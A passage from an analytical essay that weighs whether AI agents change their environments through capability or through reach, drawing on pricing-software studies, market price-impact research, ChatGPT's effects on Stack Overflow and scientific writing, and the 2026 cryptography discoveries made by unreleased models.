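In the model case, *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a French programme that helped educated young jobseekers find work. In each of 235 local employment areas, they randomly assigned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible jobseekers to the programme. After eight months, those assigned to it were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gain did not last, and part of it came at the expense of the eligible jobseekers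 left out, especially where jobs were scarce. If the trial had assigned half the jobseekers in every area to the programme, this displacement would have looked like part of the programme's success.

None of the experiments described here applies this design to AI agents serving real people. Lee's laboratory study comes closest. In it, a given model runs none, one, two or all of the four firms in a market. The study shows how a model affects rival firms that don't use it, but it simulates customers with a formula.

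Researchers could test the competing claims directly in a field version that varied the agent's skill as well as the share of shops using it. They could offer a pricing agent to shops in 200 towns, with a weaker version in half the towns and a stronger one in the other half, assign it to between 0 and 75 per cent of the shops in each town, and track prices in the shops without it. If the strict deployment claim is right, the two versions should have the same effect at any given share. If skill and reach multiply, the gap between their effects should be close to zero where few shops use the agent and widen as the share grows. If the capability claim is right, the stronger version should have a clear effect even in towns where only one shop in twenty has it.

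## Evidence from markets and platforms in use

German petrol stations offer a partial substitute for an experiment no researcher has run, which would assign pricing agents to shops in 200 towns. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to the stations in 2017, and they chose whether to use it. In some local markets no station did, in some a few did, and in others all of them did.

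### Pricing software at petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses Germany's public data on petrol prices to measure how pricing software changed stations' margins, the gap between the pump price and what the station pays for fuel.

No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, explain the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023).

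Stations that buy such software may differ from those that don't. For example, an owner who expects a good year may be more willing to buy it. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may help pay for new technology, and it is less likely to be reacting to conditions at one station.

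Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, but the increase came from stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none did. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, that would be an increase of nearly 4 cents.

If the software raised margins by judging demand better, stations without competitors should also have gained from it, but they did not. In a two-station market, one adopter sets half of the prices, but margins did not rise until the second station also adopted. The effect therefore depended heavily on the adopters' combined share of the market, and half the share produced much less than half the effect.

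The software also seems to have changed the transition kernel. Where all stations adopted it, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. The language models in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment reacted to price cuts in much the same way. Part of the petrol-station finding follows from the method, which used faster reactions to rivals as one of the signs that a station had adopted the software. The method less easily explains why stations responded differently to cuts and increases.

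Assad and colleagues could measure differences in reach but not in skill, because they could not see which program each station used. A market where every station adopted a program may have contained copies of one program or several different ones. Their results are good evidence that reach matters, but they don't show whether a better program would have raised margins further.

### Large orders and the square-root law

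Share markets offer the variation in skill that the petrol data lack. Many traders with very different strategies buy and sell the same shares, and some exchanges record who placed each order. A trader who wants a large number of shares usually splits the purchase into many small orders. Researchers have found in one market after another that the whole purchase raises the price by about

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

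Here Q is the number of shares in the whole purchase, V is the number traded in the market that day, and σ is the daily volatility, or how far the price normally moves in a day. Y is a number close to 1. Sales lower the price by the same rule, which researchers call the *square-root law*. The table is for a share that costs 50 euros and has a daily volatility of 2 per cent, with Y set to 1.

| Purchase as a fraction of the day's volume | Rise in price | Rise in cents |
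|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 3 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 10 |
| 10% | 0.63% | 32 |

To reduce this effect to a tenth, a trader has to cut the purchase to a hundredth of its size. In Cournot's market, by contrast, a newcomer's effect shrank faster than its share. Traders are therefore price-takers only when they are very small. For tiny orders the effect appears to become proportional to size, so the figure in the first row of the table may be too high.

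The simulated markets of Dicks and Gebbie and of Cheridito and Weiss also reacted more to larger orders, but their designers had chosen how the other traders behaved. Sato and Kanazawa (2024) tested the square-root law on a real market in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, using the records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. They treated consecutive orders in the same direction from the same trader as one purchase or sale, and estimated the exponent, the power of Q to which the price change is proportional. An exponent of 0.5 would mean that the price change grows with the square root of the order's size, and an exponent of 1 would mean that doubling an order doubles its effect.

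The exponent averaged 0.489 over 2,299 cases, each covering one company's shares in one of two periods. Sato and Kanazawa then simulated prices that followed a square root exactly and estimated the exponent the same way. The simulated cases also averaged 0.489, with nearly as much variation between shares, so most of the departure from 0.5 comes from the limited amount of data.

They also estimated the exponent separately for 1,293 of the most active traders and got an average of 0.493. These traders must have differed a good deal in skill, but the effect of their orders grew with order size in the same way.

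This doesn't rule out an effect of skill. If greater skill doubled the response to orders of every size, the exponent would still be 0.5 and the difference would appear in Y. Sato and Kanazawa found an average Y of 0.84 across shares and 1.5 across traders, and left what determines Y to later research.

Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, came closer to testing skill, using data from the same exchange. They kept every order's time, size and direction but shuffled the traders' identities at random, then grouped consecutive orders under each new identity as if they were one trader's purchase or sale. These artificial trades could not reflect any one trader's judgement, because nobody had planned them, but they moved the price along the same curve as real ones.

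Maitrier and colleagues conclude that the effect is "mechanical". The exchange hides who is trading, so other traders can't tell a skilled fund's order from a careless fund's, and they respond to both in the same way. The researchers also mention an unpublished 2010 experiment with completely random orders that supported the same conclusion.

Most economists have explained price impact differently, in a tradition that began with Kyle's model. Dealers, who stand ready to buy and sell, protect themselves by raising their prices after a purchase because the buyer may know something. Kyle's model predicts an effect proportional to order size, which the Tokyo data contradict, but the general idea is compatible with anonymous trading. Dealers who cannot identify the skilled traders may respond to the average skill of all traders. Shuffling identities leaves that average unchanged, so it could not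 reveal such a response. If well-informed AI agents came to place most orders, every order might move the price more, including those from unskilled traders.

Comparing the price before and after a purchase can also make skilled traders look more influential than they are. A trader who buys just before good news will see the price rise, but the news would have raised it anyway.

On present evidence, a single trader's skill makes little difference to the effect of an anonymous order of a given size. This may not hold for a trader whom others can recognise and copy. Skill at splitting orders also has limited value, because the average effect depends very little on how many pieces a purchase is split into or how long it takes, as long as the trader doesn't dominate the market while trading.

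Copies of a program trading at the same time can move a price more than each copy's users expect. Suppose ten funds run the same program, and each buys 1 per cent of a day's volume on the same afternoon. Each fund's engineers, looking only at their own order, expect the price to rise by 0.2 per cent. Maitrier and colleagues' results with shuffled purchases suggest that the square-root law also applies to the combined orders of different traders, in which case the price would rise by about 0.63 per cent.

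Because the law is regular, engineers can build it into a simulator, and a fund can use it to decide how large it should grow. Such a simulator would still leave out how other traders adapt to the program's habits. Maitrier and colleagues found a possible sign of this adaptation when, after about 50 consecutive orders from one trader, the price stopped following the rise that the formula predicts. One explanation they offer is that other traders had noticed the pattern and come forward to sell.

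### The same chatbot with and without access

A government ban can suddenly reduce how widely an AI system is used without changing its capability. On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users there. Economists used the ban to compare the public activity of Italian programmers with that of programmers in other countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

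*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that programmers affiliated with an organisation were about 50 per cent less likely to release software in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, but that output soon recovered. Total activity on GitHub showed no systematic change among either affiliated or unaffiliated programmers. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, and only small falls in their routine work, such as debugging. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days.

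The ban separates reach from capability cleanly, since programmers inside and outside Italy had been using the same model. But a few days of data can show only how people cope when a tool disappears. Employers, customers and other websites had no time to adapt. Some Italians also got round the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The small effects are therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT had changed programmers' environment over the previous four months.

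In a longer study, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) looked at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The number of weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, it fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. The researchers compared this drop with activity on four similar sites. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two were for mathematics, a subject in which the free version of ChatGPT was then weak, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams.

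Relative to these four sites, Stack Overflow's activity fell by 15 per cent on average over the six months, and by about 25 per cent by the end. The researchers consider the 25 per cent figure a lower bound because ChatGPT probably took some activity from the other sites too.

The Russian and Chinese sites differ from Stack Overflow in their users' access to the model, while the mathematics sites differ in how well the model could answer their questions. The 25 per cent figure combines both comparisons, so it can't be attributed to access or capability alone. However, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that their findings hold without the Russian and Chinese sites. In the remaining comparison, users had similar access to the model, and Stack Overflow, whose questions the model could answer better, lost more of its activity than the mathematics sites did.

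This is some of the better field evidence that capability matters. At least part of the effect probably arose because people who found ChatGPT unreliable at mathematics brought it fewer mathematical questions, so it handled a smaller fraction of them. The deployment claim allows for that, but here ChatGPT's reach differed between subjects even though people had equal access to it for each.

Differences between programming languages suggest the same. Posting about widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript fell more than posting about rare ones, and ChatGPT's training data contained far more examples of the widely used languages. Across 69 topics, the correlation between the number of GitHub projects in a language and the change in posting was −0.45.

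Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed Stack Overflow for three years after ChatGPT's release and classified samples of its questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before the release to under 7 per cent at the end, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. One would expect this if people had started asking chatbots the questions that chatbots could answer.

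These are shares of a shrinking total, though. If the number of questions on a site fell from 100 to 25, advanced questions could rise from 15 to 54 per cent of the total while their number fell from 15 to 13. Han and colleagues also say that the decline in easy questions was concentrated in topics with plenty of training data, but the evidence for that is thin. After the release, the share of basic questions fell faster by 0.13 percentage points a week in common topics and 0.11 in rare ones. Only the first change is statistically significant, but the two are close in size, and the rare topics contain so few questions that a real change there would be hard to detect.

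The effect on Stack Overflow is also a footprint in the strict sense, or close to one. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking, so a programmer who posts the same question may now wait longer for a reply. Language models also learned much of their programming from sites like this one, so an AI developer who counted on a steady supply of new answers would have less to train the next model on.

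Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend the comparison beyond May 2023, because good language models soon became available in Russia and China, and models became much better at mathematics. After that, the four sites could no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without AI.

### Scientific papers written with AI

Scientific writing has the same problem on a larger scale, since AI tools spread to almost every field and country within a few years while they kept improving. Researchers can at least measure how much the writing has changed, because language models overuse certain words.

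Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined more than 15 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. They estimated that writers had used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts, and on up to 40 per cent in some groups of papers. Vocabulary changed more than it had with the Covid pandemic. An earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), reports that the word "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected from past trends.

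In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) improved the method and got much higher figures. The word "these" illustrates how the method works.

1. On the trend from 2018 to 2022, 33 per cent of abstracts in December 2025 should have contained "these".
2. In fact 50 per cent did, an excess of 17 percentage points.
3. Some authors who used a model would have written "these" anyway, so the excess misses them.
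4. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, the excess could come only from the 67 per cent that would otherwise have lacked it.
5. The share of AI-assisted abstracts must therefore be at least 17/67, or about 25 per cent.

Combining many such words gives a tighter estimate. This method puts the share of biomedical abstracts written or edited with AI at 9 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2024 and 53 per cent in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in the main text of 89 per cent of papers from December 2025.

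The method assumes that human writing would have stayed on its old trend. But people who read a lot of AI-written text may pick up its style, while others may avoid words that now suggest AI writing. Holzwarth and colleagues think these effects are smaller and slower than direct editing by AI. If people who never use a language model have begun to write like one, the method counts their writing as AI use, though the change in their style is still an effect of AI on its environment.

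In 2025, estimated AI use was 28 per cent in papers from the United Kingdom and 85 per cent in those from South Korea. Researchers in both countries could use much the same models, so capability can't explain the gap. The need for help with English is a better explanation, since use was 37 per cent in mainly English-speaking countries and 72 per cent in the rest. Words typical of AI writing were much rarer in papers from the second group before 2023, but almost equally common in both groups by 2025. Writing therefore changed more where use was higher, but Holzwarth and colleagues infer use from these same words, so the comparison is hardly an independent test of whether wider use increases the effect.

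### A limit on submissions

The growth in AI-assisted writing has also changed the rules for authors. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the largest server for papers that journals have not yet reviewed, limited each author to two new submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the limit on arXiv's behalf and called it a stopgap. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris names AI tools as one of the causes of the rise. She writes that before these tools, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and volunteer moderators restricted the few people who went well beyond it.

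This is a clear case of a changed transition kernel. An agent that drafts and submits papers could have learned from years of records that a careful author's third paper in a month is accepted like the first two. Since October, the same action has failed. The change came from the combined share of many authors and programs, since even a very prolific one accounts for a tiny fraction of 40,000 papers. It also applies to authors who have never used AI.

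The limit did not immediately reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. That is 4 per cent more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1 per cent. One month of data is not enough to judge the policy.

### Why these totals cannot separate the causes

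Between 2023 and 2026, language models became far more capable, and far more people used them for more of their work. A monthly total can't show how much each change contributed. Submissions could double because better models let the same number of authors each write many more papers, or because many more authors started using models that hadn't improved since 2024. The sharp rise in submissions per author that Boboris reports could also have either cause, since authors may write faster once they learn to hand more of the work to the same tool.

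Some of the growth may be unrelated to AI. Submissions to arXiv also doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, and ChatGPT existed for less than two of those eight years. But that doubling took four times as long as the recent one, and AI is a likely explanation for the acceleration.

The estimates of AI-assisted writing also depend on a list of words that models overused in 2024, and newer models may overuse different ones. A more capable model that wrote more like a person would use fewer of the listed words, so the estimates could fall even if use did not.

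Better records of who uses AI would help, but they would not fully separate the effect of capability from that of deployment, because many people started using AI when it became good enough for their work. Someone who only counted users would attribute that growth to wider deployment, even though improved capability caused it.

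## Evidence from single cases: skill without reach, reach without skill, and unreleased models

Capability and reach usually grow together, so totals cannot separate their effects. A few well-known systems have had much of one and seemingly little of the other. In the table, capability means skill at the system's own task, and reach covers deployment share, action space and integration.

| | Little reach | Much reach |
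|---|---|---|
| High capability | Chess and Go programs; the Medallion fund; the unreleased AI models that found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026 | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| Low capability | A script that renames the photos on one laptop | Knight Capital's order router in 2012; CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 |

Two of these placements are open to dispute. AlphaFold has many users, but proteins don't react to it. The unreleased models' findings reached a government within months, even though the models had no public users.

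### Game programs that changed the players

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in 1997, and a free engine on a phone now plays better than any human. An engine that only plays against itself on one computer has no effect on how anyone else plays. Engines changed tournaments only because people consulted them. Long games used to stop overnight and resume the next day, but organisers gave up this practice during the 1990s because players could use an engine during the break to find the best continuation, which made it unfair.

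Go shows the same thing on a larger scale. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and retired the following year after fewer than a hundred public games against humans, a tiny fraction of all the Go that people played. But professionals studied those games closely. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades but rose soon after AlphaGo's victories, and professionals began to play more sequences that did not appear in any earlier recorded game.

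Part of the rise may come from how it was measured, since players who memorise a program's favourite openings will score well when a similar program rates their moves. Shin and colleagues also had no comparison group of professionals who had never heard of AlphaGo. But the timing is hard to explain without AlphaGo, and the change in play altered the transition kernel for other players. For example, teachers had long discouraged an early invasion of the opponent's corner. Professionals took it up after AlphaGo and its successors played it, and their opponents learned new replies, so someone who had studied only older games would now get a different reply to the same move.

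AlphaGo's skill was essential to its effect on how people play Go, since players would not have studied the games of a weak program. Its reach came from the professionals and teachers who copied its moves and passed them on.

### Proteins do not read predictions

AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Since 2022, a free database has offered its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is both highly skilled and very widely used, so one might expect it to have a large effect on its environment under either the capability claim or the deployment claim.

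A protein folds the same way whether or not anyone has predicted its shape. If AlphaFold does well on a fair sample of proteins that its developers had not seen, wider use will not make that result out of date. But a laboratory that would have spent a year working out a shape by experiment may now choose another project. AlphaFold was trained on shapes found by such experiments, so a future version would have less data to train on if laboratories stopped doing them.

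AlphaFold therefore has no effect on how proteins fold, but it may have a large effect on biologists' work. A count of its users would not reveal this difference, which depends on whether the part of the environment that the system predicts can respond to its predictions.

### A fund that stays small

Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund may be the most skilled trader on record. Gregory Zuckerman (2019), in *The Man Who Solved the Market*, puts its average return between 1988 and 2018 at 66 per cent a year before fees. The fund's computers look for small, brief patterns in prices and trade on very many of them. Renaissance stopped accepting new money from outsiders in 1993 and later returned their existing investments. It has kept the fund at around $10 billion by paying out the profits, because larger trades would move prices and reduce the returns.

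The square-root law explains why a skilled fund would do this. Under this law, a purchase moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size. Suppose a fund expects a share to gain 0.3 per cent by tomorrow, and buying 1 per cent of the day's volume raises the price by 0.2 per cent. If the fund pays that extra 0.2 per cent on every share, which slightly overstates the true cost, it gains 0.1 per cent on each. If it buys 2.25 per cent of the volume, the price rises by 0.3 per cent and the profit disappears. The fund's total profit is highest when it buys 1 per cent of the volume.

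If better forecasts let the fund find shares that will gain 0.6 per cent, its most profitable purchase rises to 4 per cent of the day's volume, which moves the price by 0.4 per cent. Doubling the fund's skill has doubled its effect on the price, but only because the fund buys four times as much. If its owners keep purchases at 1 per cent of volume, the effect stays at 0.2 per cent and the extra skill only increases their profit.

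Medallion's history fits the deployment claim, but it also shows that capability can reduce an agent's effect. A trader needs skill to estimate how much its orders move the price, and a less skilled fund with the same money might trade too much and disturb the market more.

### Does generality rescue the capability claim?

Chess engines are a counterexample to the claim that any agent sufficiently skilled at one task changes its environment. Few people who worry about advanced AI would defend that claim. They have in mind a *general* agent, one that can work on many kinds of problem, including how to influence people. A chess engine cannot try to persuade its opponent to resign, because its only actions are moves.

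This is a fair defence, but it changes the claim. Much of what makes an agent general is the range of things it can do, and that range is part of its action space. A general language model that could output only legal chess moves would probably have little more influence on the world than a chess engine does. Its general skill would matter once someone allowed it to write to people.

The game programs, Medallion and AlphaFold cannot test the general version of the claim. A proper test would need a general, very capable agent with almost no reach. Unreleased models from the leading AI companies come closest.

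### Simple software with deep access

The opposite cases come from ordinary software. On 1 August 2012, a program that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges began to malfunction at the American broker Knight Capital. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders triggered it. The function kept sending orders because it no longer registered that the exchanges had already filled them.

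While handling 212 customer orders, the program sent more than four million orders to the exchanges in 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million. The regulator found that in 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 per cent. In 37 of those stocks, it accounted for more than half the volume, and prices moved by over 10 per cent.

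Knight's program had no skill at judging shares, but anyone trading the same stocks that morning faced a market that responded to orders in a way no one would have predicted from historical records. The change lasted only until Knight shut the program down, so most of the damage was to Knight's own finances.

CrowdStrike's failure had longer-lasting effects. The company sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can stop the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small file describing new threats to look for. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the file called for 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read data that wasn't there and the computers crashed. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

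Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the low share understates the disruption. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Microsoft later began to redesign Windows so that security products could run outside its core. This changes the transition kernel for the makers of those products, because it alters what their software can do on the same machine.

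These failures refute the idea that only highly capable systems change their environment. They also suggest that more skill can mean less effect, since a program able to detect its own error would have stopped sooner. CrowdStrike probably won its deep access by making a good product, which a defender of the capability claim could cite. But that skill belonged to the company's engineers, and the software still had its access when it failed at a very simple task.

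### From unreleased models to the Bitcoin price

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

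Other people had already acted on the findings by then. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies began private talks with the US government in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The officials included staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

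The government first spoke publicly on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US bodies jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum* standards, newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. It also told them to find and remove several older methods, some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken those methods.

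The joint American statement reported no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA called the threat significant in its own statement. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two in a report carried by the Korea Herald as *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). They may be compatible, since a threat can be serious and still take years to arrive, but neither statement gave enough detail to judge.

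Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, confirmed the next day that it was new and valid. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, also backed the American guidance.

Markets reacted to a still less precise version of the news. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a private briefing, and on the evening of 2 December he told his followers to assume that the discoveries affected any system using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of encryption. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to authorise payments. Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, reports that Bitcoin's price fell from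 about $59,300 shortly after the posts to about $50,900 the next morning. Prince deleted one of his most alarming replies and softened his tone within hours.

Bitcoin recovered some of that loss the same day, then fell below $42,000 on 5 December, its lowest price since January 2024, according to Cabral's *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (2026). After the companies' reassurance later that day, the price rose by about $1,400 within three minutes but lost the whole gain by mid-afternoon, according to a report relayed in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

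### How much of this did the models cause?

Bitcoin was already falling before the government's warning. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, notes that it had fallen by more than 40 per cent since 4 September. Its price of about $43,000 therefore implies a September price of at least $72,000, so at least roughly two-fifths of the fall came before the warning. A large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October had also hurt confidence. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) adds that investors expected interest rates to rise, which tends to reduce demand for risky assets.

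Traders who had borrowed money to buy cryptocurrency made the fall steeper. Torpey cites data showing that falling prices forced the sale of more than $2 billion of these holdings. There is no public evidence that the discoveries affect the mathematics that Bitcoin uses. The warnings probably triggered the sudden fall on 3 December, but its size depended on debts, rumours and anxiety that had little to do with what the models found.

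A lower price is mostly a change in the state of the market. The faster move to new encryption is a better example of a footprint, because once a bank stops accepting the old methods, a program that still uses them cannot connect, even though the same request worked the day before. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027.

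Only this acceleration counts as the models' effect, because the switch was already under way. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that Google recommended a 2029 deadline in March. In June, President Trump ordered federal agencies to complete the switch by 2035, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. The AI discoveries may have brought some organisations' plans forward by about two years. It is not yet known whether they will meet the new dates.

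The discoveries also led people to restrict AI models, so in this respect a gain in capability narrowed the action space. Torpey cites a report that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography. Both companies are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. A researcher who asks for that kind of help may now get a refusal where an earlier version would have answered.

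### Two readings of the same events

On the capability reading, the effect grew because the models became good enough to find the weaknesses, while their reach stayed roughly the same. These models had no public users and no authority over anybody's encryption, yet two governments and several of the world's largest companies responded to what they found. Older models at the same companies had much the same access to researchers, who could already contact the government.

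Anthropic's other discovery that week supports this reading. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack, found with unreleased Claude models, on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic had already shown the work to the government and outside cryptographers, so it reached the people who mattered. The cryptographers concluded that the attack would need far more computing power than existing methods, which are already impractical, and the NSA left the standards as they were. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) also distinguishes the two discoveries, which many people had confused. Anthropic used similar channels for both, but only the more serious finding changed official advice.

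But the two findings also differed in their targets. The published attack concerned standards that many organisations are only beginning to adopt, while the secret one concerned methods already in use across the internet. A flaw in an unused cipher would have caused no alarm, however much skill it took to find. A discovery's reach therefore depends partly on how widely its subject is used, and people had built a great deal on the older mathematics long before any AI model examined it.

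If an agent's effect depends on deployment, the reach in this case came from the people who passed the findings on. Researchers chose to run the tests and report the results. Officials decided when to warn the public, and executives with large audiences added their own interpretations. During the months when the companies and the government kept the matter private, neither banks nor Bitcoin traders reacted. The public response began when people announced the discoveries. This before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the companies won't say exactly when they made the discoveries, and their models may have improved between the summer and December.

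The researchers and officials are part of the model's environment, so their response belongs to its footprint even if they are credited with the effect. Their role shows that the model had this effect through integration, since a few researchers read what it wrote and could take it directly to the NSA.

These events are therefore evidence against the strict deployment claim, that capability has no effect of its own, because a weaker model with the same readers would have had nothing to report. They don't establish the strong capability claim, that skill is enough whatever the agent's reach, because the same mathematics would have changed nothing if nobody had read it. Both comparisons fit the view that an agent's effect is its skill multiplied by its reach, provided that reach includes the influence of the agent's readers as well as their number.

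The deployment reading gives too little weight to the fact that an expert can check a mathematical discovery, unlike most advice. A stranger with no reputation or contacts who sent a correct attack on a major cipher to a few cryptographers might soon get a government's attention. The skill would then largely have created the reach. The public could not check the findings of December 2026 and had to rely on the authority of the NSA and the companies. The officials and cryptographers who saw the details did not have to rely on that authority, and the quality of the mathematics may have mattered more to them than who had sent it.

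### Other restricted models and other warnings

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

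A flaw that a model finds has no effect on users until somebody repairs it or exploits it. At the time of the announcement, more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired. Each repair changes the transition kernel for attackers, since a method of breaking in that used to work now fails. The model's skill determined how many flaws it found, but the number of repairs depended on how quickly a limited number of people could check the reports, write the repairs and get users to install them.

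Restricting a model may also only delay its effects. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning on 22 June 2026, according to the NSA's listing. CyberScoop reported that they expected the hacking abilities of the most advanced models to become widely available within the year, despite the companies' efforts to restrict them. The agencies cited no particular evidence for this forecast. If they were right, a restricted model's low deployment share is a poor guide to the share that equally capable models will have a few months later.

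Warnings can also spread widely when the danger is small. In October 2026, flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, led to fears that much of the internet would go offline. Sabin reports that hackers found the flaws much harder to exploit than early warnings had suggested. The alarm came more from the number of websites that depended on PHP and the lack of clear information about the flaws than from the danger they posed.

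Sabin warns that after several scares of this kind, fewer people may believe the next one. A government could then issue the same warning in the same circumstances and get a weaker response, which would be a change in the transition kernel. Nobody has measured such a decline. The technology companies reacted in December by moving their deadlines within days, which suggests that specialists still took warnings seriously.

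### What a handful of cases can settle

One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, even if the case is not typical. Chess engines show that great skill at a task does not always change the environment. CrowdStrike's update shows that a system without much skill can still change it, and the cryptography findings show that a model can affect the wider world before its release.

An engineer usually needs to know how much an agent's effect will grow if its skill doubles, or if twice as many people use it. A trial like the one proposed for pricing agents in 200 towns could measure this because it would use the same unit throughout. The single cases can't, because their effects are measured in cancelled flights, winning chances at Go and the price of Bitcoin. The cases also differ in much besides skill and reach. For instance, Knight's router made an error, while AlphaGo worked as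 its designers intended.

These cases are also far from a random sample, because people write about systems that caused a disaster or astonished an expert. Most of the world's software is more like a script that renames photos, and nobody publishes a study of how little such a script changed. If AI companies tested 200 unreleased models and only one found something that led a government to act, reporters would cover that one, and readers would greatly overestimate the effect of a typical model.

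A fair estimate would require a record of every such test, including those with no findings. The US government may already have part of that record. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them without explaining why it keeps this oversight quiet.

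## What follows for robustness guarantees

Engineers often have to decide how far to trust an agent before anyone has measured its effect on its environment. One cautious approach is to require acceptable performance across a range of possible environments instead of a single expected one. This kind of guarantee can still hold when the environment changes in response to the agent, but only up to a limit. How soon the agent reaches that limit depends on whether its effect grows with its capability or with how widely it is deployed.

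### Planning for the worst kernel

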